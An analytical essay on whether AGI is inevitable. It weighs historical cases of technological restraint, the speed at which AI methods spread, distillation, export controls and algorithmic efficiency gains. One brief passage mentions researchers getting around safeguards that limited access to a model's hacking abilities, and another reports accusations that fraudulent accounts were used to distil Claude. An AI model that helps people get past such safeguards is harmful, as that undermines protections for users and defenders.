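Every country that tested a fission bomb before 1970 later built a hydrogen bomb, but many countries that could have built nuclear weapons chose not to. Both facts are consistent with the inevitability argument, which requires only that someone, somewhere, builds what people understand. Testing the argument requires finding technologies that people understood and wanted but nobody built. These are harder to find than one would expect from lists of abandoned inventions.

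### Two collections of cases

The largest list of technologies that people held back from was compiled by Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance. It has about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed a technology, chose not to pursue it, or abandoned it after developing it. The cases include decisions by a single country or company, coordinated decisions, and restraint imposed by outsiders. Maas rated how strong the restraint was and how well each case transfers to AGI, but he called these ratings subjective. He also said that many of the cases needed much more analysis, so the 160 should be read as leads rather than confirmed cases.

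Maas's Verfassungsblog essay gives some striking examples of restraint. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread "death dust". Other examples are not really restraint. Weavers worked for five thousand years without the flying shuttle, apparently because nobody thought of it until 1733. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time probably mattered more. Many cases involve only one or two countries, so they cannot show that the whole world held back.

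The list also has the same flaw as the lists of multiple discoveries. It shows that restraint happens but not how often, because nobody has counted the technologies that people understood and did build. Maas thinks, plausibly, that the list probably undercounts restraint, because unbuilt weapons leave few records while failed arms treaties are well known.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, used a narrower definition. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* collects cases in which concern about ethics or harm to others outweighed a large incentive. The group has investigated three cases and lists about a dozen more as plausible. Jeffrey Heninger did the research, and the group summarises the lessons in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*

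The first case is geoengineering, which here means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. It might bring benefits worth $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion a year, but scientists and activists have opposed even small experiments. The second is nuclear power. Italy banned it, and American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build. The third is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made COVID-19 vaccines available more than a month earlier, but nobody ran one for COVID-19 until several vaccines had passed ordinary trials.

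Of the three technologies, only geoengineering comes close to having gone unused. Many countries have nuclear power stations, and researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018. AI Impacts also questions how tempting the technologies were to the people who could have pursued them. Society might have gained trillions of dollars from an earlier vaccine, but its manufacturer would have received only a small part of that.

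Geoengineering shows how a small scientific community can hold back a field, and how easily that restraint can end. Researchers treated the subject as taboo until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke with this custom. Within two years, the number of papers on geoengineering had grown more than twentyfold.

### Human cloning

Human reproductive cloning means producing a baby with the same genes as an existing person. To clone an animal, scientists remove the nucleus from an egg, fuse the egg with a body cell from the animal they want to copy, and apply an electric jolt. If the egg starts to divide, they implant it in a surrogate mother. After about 250 failures, this method produced Dolly the sheep, whose birth became public in February 1997.

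Several people soon announced that they would clone a human. *Human reproductive cloning* (Greely, 2020) mentions a physicist, two fertility doctors and Clonaid, a company founded by the Raëlians, a religious group. American regulators stopped work at Clonaid's laboratory in West Virginia, and the company moved to the Bahamas. By 2004 it claimed to have produced 14 cloned babies, but it allowed no independent tests and few people believed it.

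In fact nobody yet knew how to clone a human. Cloned human embryos died after a few cell divisions, and a South Korean team that claimed success in 2004 had fabricated its results. In 2013 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon made cloned human embryos that lived long enough to provide stem cells, but the group was not trying to produce babies. In January 2018 a Chinese group reported the first cloned monkeys. About 80 embryos had led to six pregnancies and two live births.

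How long restraint has lasted therefore depends on when one starts counting. Dolly was announced almost 30 years ago, but technical failure is enough to explain why there were no human clones for the first 16 years. The better test of restraint began in 2013, or perhaps in 2018. Telangana Today (2026) reports that human cloning has still not happened and names safety as the main barrier.

The law explains only part of this. More than 50 countries had banned human cloning by 2007, but many others never did, and there is no binding worldwide ban, for reasons described in *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017). France and Germany asked the United Nations for a treaty in 2001. Some governments refused to ban reproductive cloning alone, because that might seem to approve of cloning embryos for research, and others refused to give up the research. In 2005 the General Assembly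 settled for an ambiguous, non-binding declaration, with 84 countries in favour, 34 against and 37 abstaining. UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, discussed a treaty again from 2008 to 2011 without reaching agreement.

Sandberg thinks the restriction on human cloning succeeded because very few people want a clone. The risks must also put off many who do. Only 2 to 5 per cent of cloned animal embryos grew into healthy offspring, according to Leahy's *Reproductive Cloning Could Be "Inevitable"* (2007). Medical researchers also lost much of their interest in cloning after they learned to turn ordinary skin cells into stem cells without eggs or embryos. Greely is still surprised that no human clones have been reported, since there are more egocentric billionaires than ever and some openly pursue immortality.

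That demand may now be appearing. Futurism describes a report that the founders of R3 Bio, a start-up with billionaire backers, want to grow "brainless clones" that could receive the brains of old or sick people. The company has distanced itself from the idea.

### Edited embryos

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the child can pass on to later generations. It became much more practical in 2012, when Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues described how to use CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Scientists widely agreed that it was too early to make babies this way.

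This restraint lasted about six years. In November 2018 the world learned that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had edited embryos to make children resistant to HIV, and that two babies had been born. A third was born a few months later. At the end of 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime.

He did not need a large laboratory or the support of his profession, and the authorities acted only after the births. The restraint failed to prevent the first edited baby, but it may have done better at preventing others. In *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, Heninger counts only one researcher who has created edited babies. Greely suggests that the prison sentence may have deterred some ambitious scientists, or merely taught them to choose more carefully where they work. Parents also have little need for editing,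 because clinics can already test embryos for many inherited diseases and implant a healthy one. But by 2025 several American start-ups were openly raising money to develop embryo editing.

### Biological weapons

Several countries built biological weapons in the twentieth century, so this case is about whether governments can give up a technology they already have. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, but it created no body to inspect for compliance.

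The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a breach, but they grasped its scale only after a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

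The largest known breach of the Biological Weapons Convention went on for about 17 years after the treaty came into force. Laboratories that make vaccines use much of the same equipment as those that make weapons, and no outsider had the right to inspect them. A ban on AGI that relied only on promises would be open to similar cheating, since a government could describe a forbidden project as ordinary AI research.

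Heninger notes that no country now openly has a biological weapons programme. The reasons are partly military, since germs act slowly, commanders cannot easily control where they spread, and a country with nuclear weapons has little need of biological ones. Sandberg gives some of the credit to a strong taboo, but he thinks the danger may be growing.

### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s engineers knew how to build a portable laser that could permanently blind a soldier from a long distance. The United States was developing laser weapons that could damage eyes, and a Chinese company offered one for sale in 1995. That October a United Nations conference adopted a protocol banning weapons designed to blind people, and it came into force in July 1998. Sandberg quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross as saying that the production and spread of these weapons had "appeared imminent".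 According to the Red Cross, this was the first time since 1868, when governments outlawed exploding bullets, that they had banned a weapon of military interest before its use on the battlefield.

The protocol has been in force for 28 years, and most countries have supported it. It is a better example than cloning in one respect, because the technology worked and armies had shown interest in it. But armies gave up very little, since they had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy and the protocol allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily or damage sensors. Sandberg thinks such lasers may partly get around the ban. A country that wanted a blinding weapon would also have little left to invent.

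### Did anyone want them enough?

In three of the four cases, demand was weak or a good substitute existed. The exception is biological weapons, which the Soviet Union wanted badly enough to break a treaty. Someone who believes AGI is inevitable can therefore argue that these cases are weak evidence that it can be prevented, because AGI would offer far more money and power.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes that regulation may delay the economic effects of AI but is unlikely to block them. Hardly any past technology could have raised economic output tenfold, so the closest comparisons are the beginnings of farming and the machines of the Industrial Revolution. England tried to keep its industrial technologies from spreading abroad but did not slow them much.

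But England was trying to stop other countries from copying machines that already worked. Heninger argues that it is much easier to prevent an innovation than its spread, because someone copying it has the design and knows that it is worth having. Innovation also tends to depend on unusual concentrations of skill and money in a few cities, and if regulation destroys one of these concentrations, it often doesn't reappear elsewhere. The English case doesn't show whether governments could have agreed not to develop the steam engine, since none tried.

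In further reply to the objection about demand, Maas argues that when a country turns down a powerful technology, people tend to conclude afterwards that it was never viable, or that the country would have raced for it otherwise. If the only evidence of low demand is that nobody built the technology, the claim that people build whatever they want enough becomes true by definition. Testing that claim requires evidence of demand from before the decision. There is some for blinding lasers. For cloning, there are public announcements by people who meant to do it, though these suggest a few enthusiasts rather than a large market.

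### Claims without a deadline

Most of these cases are also too recent to show that anyone has given up a technology for good. Someone may still clone a human next year, for example. Heninger says that most of the evidence concerns worldwide pauses of about 50 years, which is useful for thinking about a pause of a century but much less useful for one of a thousand years.

MIT Technology Review's *Dolly at 10* (2007) suggested that there might be a genuine report of a cloned human baby within ten years. There was none. In the same year, the United Nations University (2007) published a warning from Brendan Tobin, a lawyer who had studied the subject, that without a ban it was "just a matter of time" before human clones existed. Governments never agreed on a ban, and there are still no known human clones, but Tobin gave no date, so his forecast can't yet be called wrong.

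The claim that someone will eventually build AGI has the same form. Building AGI once would prove the claim, but no finite period without AGI can refute it, because someone could still build AGI later.

History can still put limits on how likely a technology is to appear in any one year. If the chance were 5 per cent every year, a pause in building it would have only about an 8 per cent chance of lasting 50 years (0.95 to the power of 50), so a pause that long is some evidence that the yearly chance was lower. If the chance were 1 per cent every year, the pause would have about a 60 per cent chance of lasting that long, so 50 years of restraint cannot rule out a yearly chance of 1 per cent. Even this calculation overstates the evidence for restraint if one looks only at pauses that are famous for having lasted.

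A claim that history cannot refute may still be true. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture offers a reason to believe it, which is that progress in other fields makes a neglected technology steadily easier to build. Sandberg stresses that the conjecture covers all of history, while most studies of how chance and choice shape technology look at short periods. But even if AGI is certain to arrive eventually, a ban might delay it for ten thousand years, and most people who want a ban would consider that a success.

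### Sandberg's conditions

Sandberg compares many kinds of bans, including several on ordinary consumer goods, and finds that none was completely effective. Bans can still work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure or its use is obvious, when few people want it, and when decisions and enforcement are centralized. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives are strong, and when many regulators, developers or customers are involved.

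Online gambling in the United States shows that a restriction can work when it is enforced at a single point. A 2006 law stopped banks and credit card companies from processing payments to gambling sites, but did not target gamblers. Some people got around it, but a large market aimed at Americans did not develop. Bans on recreational drugs tend to fail because small groups can make the drugs in secret and many people want them.

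How AGI scores depends partly on how much compute it needs.

| Condition for a ban to work | If AGI needs a very large data centre | If AGI needs only ordinary computers |
|---|---|---|
| Large, visible infrastructure or obvious use | Mostly met | Not met |
| Few people want it | Not met | Not met |
| Single point of decision and enforcement | Partly met | Not met |

Even in the favourable case, the first condition is only mostly met, because officials can easily see a data centre but not what it is used for. AI Impacts points out that they could recognise a nuclear power station early in its construction, but might struggle to tell a data centre training an AI system from one updating a search engine. They would have to check what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

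AGI fails the second condition in both columns, since companies and armed forces already want it. Maas also notes that restraint has been easier when a technology took a long time to develop and yielded no profitable products in the meantime. AI developers can sell many of the systems they build on the way to AGI, which helps pay for the next ones. Demand for AGI might fall as it did for cloned embryos, which researchers lost interest in when they found a simpler source of stem cells. AI systems well short of AGI might similarly satisfy many of the customers who would otherwise pay for AGI. But this would help only if developers could improve those systems without getting closer to AGI.

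The supply of chips is promising on the third condition. Heninger observes that at several stages of production, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work. But several governments would have to decide whether to restrict them. The failed cloning treaty is a discouraging precedent. Nearly every government opposed cloning babies, but they could not agree on a treaty because they disagreed about research that used the same technique. Governments that all feared superintelligence might likewise fail to agree on how much ordinary AI research to allow.

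Sandberg observes that bans affect research and business more than the use of existing technology, because researchers usually work openly and depend on funding and reputation, while criminals are already breaking the law. Drug laws did not stop people from taking drugs, but they drastically reduced scientific research into them. This favours a ban on AGI if building it still takes a great deal of research, but not if it takes only a known method and a few computers.

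AGI could move from the middle column of the table to the right-hand one over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that officials could monitor AI chips largely because making them is complex and concentrated in a few places, but adds that better methods could greatly reduce the compute needed. Heninger expects such improvements to slow considerably under a long ban, as money and talent move to other industries. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that most AI chips are in American data centres, but that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and that nobody knows how far the chips could spread before governments lost the ability to restrain AI.

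## How quickly do others match a new AI method?

A ban that relied on scarce chips would weaken sooner if better methods spread quickly, as they now seem to. When a leading company releases a model with a new ability, rivals usually match it within months. This supports premise 3 of the inevitability argument only if the rivals found the methods themselves, though people often treat it as proof that one group's restraint is pointless.

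### Five ways to catch up

A second group can catch up with the leader by reading a published paper, working out the method independently, hiring people who already know it, training its own model on the outputs of the leader's model, or obtaining the leader's weights. All of these except independent discovery require somebody to have succeeded first. The other four explain why a company can't keep an advantage for long, but not why AGI would arrive if the leading companies stopped looking for it.

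People who change jobs can pass on tacit knowledge as well as facts. The eight Google researchers who introduced the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, had all left the company by the end of 2023, and several had founded rivals. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that researchers also move to the leading companies. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at the Chinese company DeepSeek, after adjusting for prices.

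Others can match a model most quickly by obtaining its weights, which need no further training. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone posted them online for anyone to download.

Rediscovery is rarely completely independent, because the second group usually knows that the first has succeeded, as it did with the hydrogen bomb. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. Once one laboratory has done something, others realise that they can do it too and put far more effort into trying. Within seven months, for example, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, although little information about it was public.

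A group with little compute may also test the right idea and reject it. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, trained small language models at two sizes to compare several well-known improvements. Some helped at both sizes, but others made the smaller models worse and showed signs of helping only as the models grew. German physicists wrongly rejected carbon as a moderator after a bad measurement, and an AI researcher could make a similar mistake even with accurate measurements if the experiment was too small. Knowing that a larger laboratory already uses the method would be a reason to persist.

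### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights that wrote unusually coherent text. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce misleading news or spam, so at first it released only a version less than a tenth of the size. Larger versions followed in May and August.

OpenAI withheld the full weights, the training data and the training code. But it published a paper that described the architecture and explained how it had collected the data, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. Anyone with enough compute could follow the same method.

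OpenAI reported on 20 August 2019 that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had yet published a full-sized model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced in June that he would release his version, but changed his mind after discussing the risks with OpenAI and others. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently studied at Brown University, published a full-sized version. They had adapted another team's public code and rebuilt the dataset from OpenAI's description. They estimated that the computing would cost about $50,000, and they used free cloud credits. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

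The staged release kept a model of this size from the public for about six months. As with Philip Zimmermann's encryption program, one release was enough to make the others' restraint ineffective. Yet the episode is poor evidence for premise 3, because Gokaslan and Cohen were following a method that OpenAI had mostly published, even though it withheld the model itself. OpenAI had also said from the start that other researchers could reproduce the model, and that the delay was meant to give people time to discuss the consequences.

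### o1 and the first reasoning models

OpenAI published much less about its next important method. On 12 September 2024 it released o1-preview, a "reasoning model" that writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and its weights change to favour whatever led to good answers. It reported that results improved with more of this training and when the model spent longer on its working. It did not publish the training procedure, and it showed users only a summary of the model's working.

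On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI announced o1, two Chinese companies announced reasoning models that matched it on several tests. DeepSeek published R1 with its weights, and Moonshot AI published a report on Kimi k1.5. Both companies explained their methods in some detail.

DeepSeek started with a language model it had already built and gave it mathematics and programming problems with answers that a computer could check. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for presenting them in the required format. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without any worked examples of reasoning. R1-Zero's success rate on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent during training. The final R1, which learned from some worked examples, reached 79.8 per cent.

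Moonshot also relied mainly on rewards for correct answers. Many researchers had guessed that o1 used something more elaborate, such as a search through branching lines of reasoning or a second model that graded each step. Moonshot used neither. DeepSeek reported that it tried both but could not make either work well. This suggests that DeepSeek found its method by experiment rather than from an OpenAI insider, who could have told it to skip them.

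The two Chinese companies look like a modern case of multiple discovery, but OpenAI had already shown them that the approach worked and named the kind of training responsible. DeepSeek had also been working in this direction before o1 appeared. In February 2024 it described a mathematics model trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm that it later used for R1, so its search took longer than the 130 days. Given this earlier work, DeepSeek would probably have arrived at something similar without o1, though perhaps considerably later, since it might not have known how much further to push the training.

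The o1 episode supports premise 3 much better than the GPT-2 episode does, but it does not show that others would have found the method if everyone, including DeepSeek, had been forbidden to look for it.

### Training on another model's outputs

DeepSeek's critics offered a different explanation for R1. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models for distillation. Distillation here means sending a model many questions, collecting its replies and training another model to produce similar ones. The second model gains some of the first model's ability, even though its developer never sees the first model's weights or learns how it was trained.

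In a later paper on R1 in *Nature* (2025), DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages in its training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not added them deliberately. It also could not have copied o1's reasoning directly from the product, because OpenAI had hidden that reasoning. Distillation may therefore have improved the model DeepSeek started from, but it poorly explains R1-Zero's progress during reinforcement learning.

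The accusations became more specific in February 2026. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Outsiders cannot check these numbers, which come from Anthropic's records. OpenAI and Anthropic both compete with the companies they accused.

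If the numbers are right, they matter much more for MiniMax than for DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while about 4 billion were enough to distil R1 into smaller models. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were as long on average as MiniMax's, they contained only about 1.2 billion tokens. That might help with particular skills, but it is unlikely to explain DeepSeek's general progress.

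DeepSeek's own experiments show that distillation can work very well on a narrow range of tasks. The company trained several smaller models on R1's outputs, and one with 32 billion weights solved 72.6 per cent of the AIME problems, not far below R1's score. But the success rate fell to 55.5 per cent for a model with 7 billion weights and 28.9 per cent for one with 1.5 billion. Distilled models may also do better on the tests their developers had in mind than on other work.

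Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed to approach a leading model's general abilities severalfold, but probably not by the factor of ten that separates many followers from the leaders. To get reasoning that works across many kinds of task, a developer probably still has to run its own reinforcement learning. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, also spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying doesn't give them a complete method.

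Skill is part of the explanation too. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, makes the GLM models, which are among the strongest whose weights anyone can download. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* suggests that the simplest reason for their quality is that the company is very skilled. Zhipu released its first GLM model in March 2021 and one with 130 billion weights in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

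However much distillation helps followers catch up, it cannot produce the first AGI, because it requires access to a model that already has the abilities being copied. The owner of such a model could refuse to sell access.

### How far behind are the followers?

The easiest way to measure how fast abilities spread is to compare open-weight models, which anyone may download, with the best closed models, which only their developers hold. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no closed model was clearly better, using an index that combines many tests. The average lag between the two dates was four months. It would be six months if the open-weight model had to have the higher estimated score, rather than a plausible chance of being as good.

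The true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers focus on the public ones. Companies also don't always release their best closed models. Models with similar scores aren't always similarly useful, either. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, both from 2026, can do many of the programming tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

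The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the best closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that harder test, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been the best of its time, so it was more than seven months behind.

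The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. The table also includes a study by Lyptus Research, which The Decoder reported, and later results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Source | What it measured | Open-weight lag |
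|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | About 4 months |
| The Decoder, 2026 | Offensive cyber tasks | About 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
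| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

It is unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI had measured a cyber lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the lag has shortened on its tests. Epoch AI's general figure rose slightly, and its cyber figure for October is at the top of AISI's range from July. These organisations use different tests and rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another. The lag also varies with the size of the advance. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on a test of writing machine-learning code.

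All of these lags are much shorter than the years it took outsiders to rediscover GCHQ's and IBM's secrets. But we can't tell from a lag whether the followers copied a method or discovered it independently. Suppose two companies with the same resources discover everything independently, but one starts four months later. It will always be four months behind, just as it would be if it copied everything the other did and took four months to do it.

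A company that makes its own discoveries would differ visibly from one that copies the leader only if the leader stopped. The independent company would continue, while the copier would catch up and then have nothing left to copy. Nobody has observed this at the frontier of AI. Epoch AI found that every frontier model between 2023 and the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025 came from the United States, and that Chinese models were an average of seven months behind. Chinese companies have made important discoveries of their own, but they have always had somebody ahead of them to show what was possible. Their short lag is therefore good evidence that a leader cannot keep others from AGI once it has built it, but much weaker evidence about what they would build without a leader.

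### What export law reaches

Governments could try to lengthen the lag by restricting what companies share abroad. American export rules do not cover published information, so a company needs no licence to share a training method it has described in a freely available paper or weights it has posted for anyone to download. Court rulings that treat source code as speech would make this exclusion hard to remove. The rules do cover secret methods, but they generally require a licence only for sharing them with embargoed countries and certain users, such as some foreign armed forces.

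In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a control on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP). It exempted any model whose weights were public. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

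The formal repeal came 18 months later, when a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed the entry for model weights from the US control list (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The same rule tightened controls on chips, and BIS (2026) presents it as a way to stop foreign companies from getting around those controls by using data centres in third countries.

Between the two rules, the government briefly imposed a broader restriction. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use its Fable and Mythos models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Officials had reportedly taken notice of the company because researchers had found a way around safeguards that kept users from the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at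 short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two ways in which the controls were legally new. The department had not previously treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export, provided no code or technical information changed hands. Congress was still considering a bill that would give the department power over such access, which suggests the department may not already have had it. One of Anthropic's customers sued.

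On 26 June, the department exempted some trusted organisations from the restriction on one model, Mythos 5. Digital Policy Alert records that it withdrew the whole directive on 30 June, after 18 days. No court had settled whether the directive was lawful. If it had lasted, it could have obstructed distillation by foreign companies, because distillation requires access to a model's outputs, but it would not have stopped them from finding the same methods independently.

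China has its own controls. In August 2020 it added some AI technologies to its list of restricted exports, including algorithms that recommend content based on users' behaviour. This gave the government a say over any sale of the video service TikTok, because its Chinese parent company had developed the recommendation algorithm. In early 2025 American newspapers reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely. Travel limits target knowledge that people carry with them, which may be hard to get from papers. But Chinese companies have continued to publish their methods and weights, so foreigners can still learn a great deal from these.

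### Time to adapt

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks that controls of this kind cannot keep a dangerous ability out of most people's hands for long. In her 2025 essay "Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse", she points out that the first system with a new ability is usually so expensive to build that only a few companies can afford it. The cost of reaching the same level then falls as methods and chips improve, so more groups can afford it each year. A government that wanted to exclude them all would have to control ever smaller amounts of hardware and watch ever more people, which Toner considers both unrealistic and dangerously authoritarian.

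She concludes that governments should concentrate on the time between when an ability first appears and when it becomes widely available, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". They could use it to prepare, for example by repairing vulnerable software or making it harder to order the DNA of dangerous viruses. AISI likewise treats the lag of open-weight models as time for people who defend computer networks to prepare.

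The time can be very short. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the AI model GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Defenders in that position have to deliver fixes faster as well as find the flaws.

Toner's argument is persuasive about misuse, where the danger grows with the number of people who have a system and defences can improve. It applies less well if the danger comes from the first AGI. An adaptation buffer begins when somebody builds the system, so it would begin too late if the builder could not control that system.

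Toner relies on falling costs, which also depend on continued research, and a ban might end most of that research. How long this would delay AGI depends on how far the required compute could still fall.

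## Are algorithms enough without large amounts of compute?

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, estimates that the company spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in early 2019. Seven years later, training a model with his program nanochat cost $73 and took three hours on eight H100s, a common NVIDIA chip for AI. The model matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) guesses that this 600-fold saving combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better training data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from software that makes fuller use of the chips.

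Premise 4 of the inevitability argument is that knowing the algorithm for AGI is enough to build it. This is false if building AGI takes a data centre that few can afford, but it could become true if the cost falls as the cost of training GPT-2 did.

### The same performance for less compute

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a new method needs to reach the same level of performance, such as a given score on a test. If the old method needs C operations and the new one needs C/f, the gain is f. With a tenfold gain, a developer can match the old performance with a tenth of the compute, or use the same compute to reach performance that would previously have taken ten times as much.

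This measure leaves out the price of chips, so it would not count the factor of 6 that Byrnes attributes to hardware, but it does count better data. It also treats f as a single number, which makes sense only if the new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study of several hundred past models, estimated that language model training methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. It assumed that this gain did not depend on how much compute was used. If anyone could have had the same gain on any computer, controlling hardware would look nearly hopeless.

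### Where the 22,000-fold gain came from

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the gain to particular inventions. They ran ablation experiments on a small transformer, replacing five of its parts one at a time with older equivalents and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. The parts included the rule for adjusting the weights and the method for representing word order. Most of the newer versions improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two.

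The gains also overlapped. The separate estimates multiply to 21.7-fold, but when Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer directly with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design before 2017, the transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient. They then multiplied this figure by published estimates for three improvements they had not tested: better data (3-fold), better ways of dividing text into tokens (about 1.6-fold), and "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of the network for each token (2-fold). The total was still only about 76-fold, roughly 1/290 of the earlier estimate.

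They explain most of the shortfall by the size of their models. Some inventions save a larger proportion of compute as training runs grow, so experiments on small models miss most of the benefit. To test this, they trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes and measured the error in predicting text, after subtracting the part that they assumed no model could remove. With C operations of training compute, the remaining error was approximately

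transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067).

If the two errors are set equal, the compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer is proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each time the transformer's compute grows tenfold, the LSTM's has to grow about 24-fold, so the transformer's advantage becomes about 2.4 times as large. The measured advantage was 7.9-fold on an easy target and 29-fold on a harder one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2017 gives an advantage of 77-fold.

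The other scale-dependent change corrected earlier advice on how to use extra compute. A developer with more compute can train a larger model, train on more data, or both. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most of the extra compute on model size. Two years later a DeepMind team found that size and data should grow in equal proportion, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. The mistake made little difference at the scale Kaplan's team had studied, but it mattered more as models grew.

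Gundlach and colleagues extended both trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their estimate for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they attribute a 352-fold gain to replacing LSTMs with transformers, 3.7-fold to the Chinchilla correction and 2.6-fold to everything else they included, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two gains, which depend on scale, make up 88 per cent of the total when measured logarithmically, as the gains multiply. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained.

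If this is right, a person with only a small computer would have gained less than 100-fold from learning every important method published in those 11 years, while a company with a large data centre would have gained by a factor of thousands.

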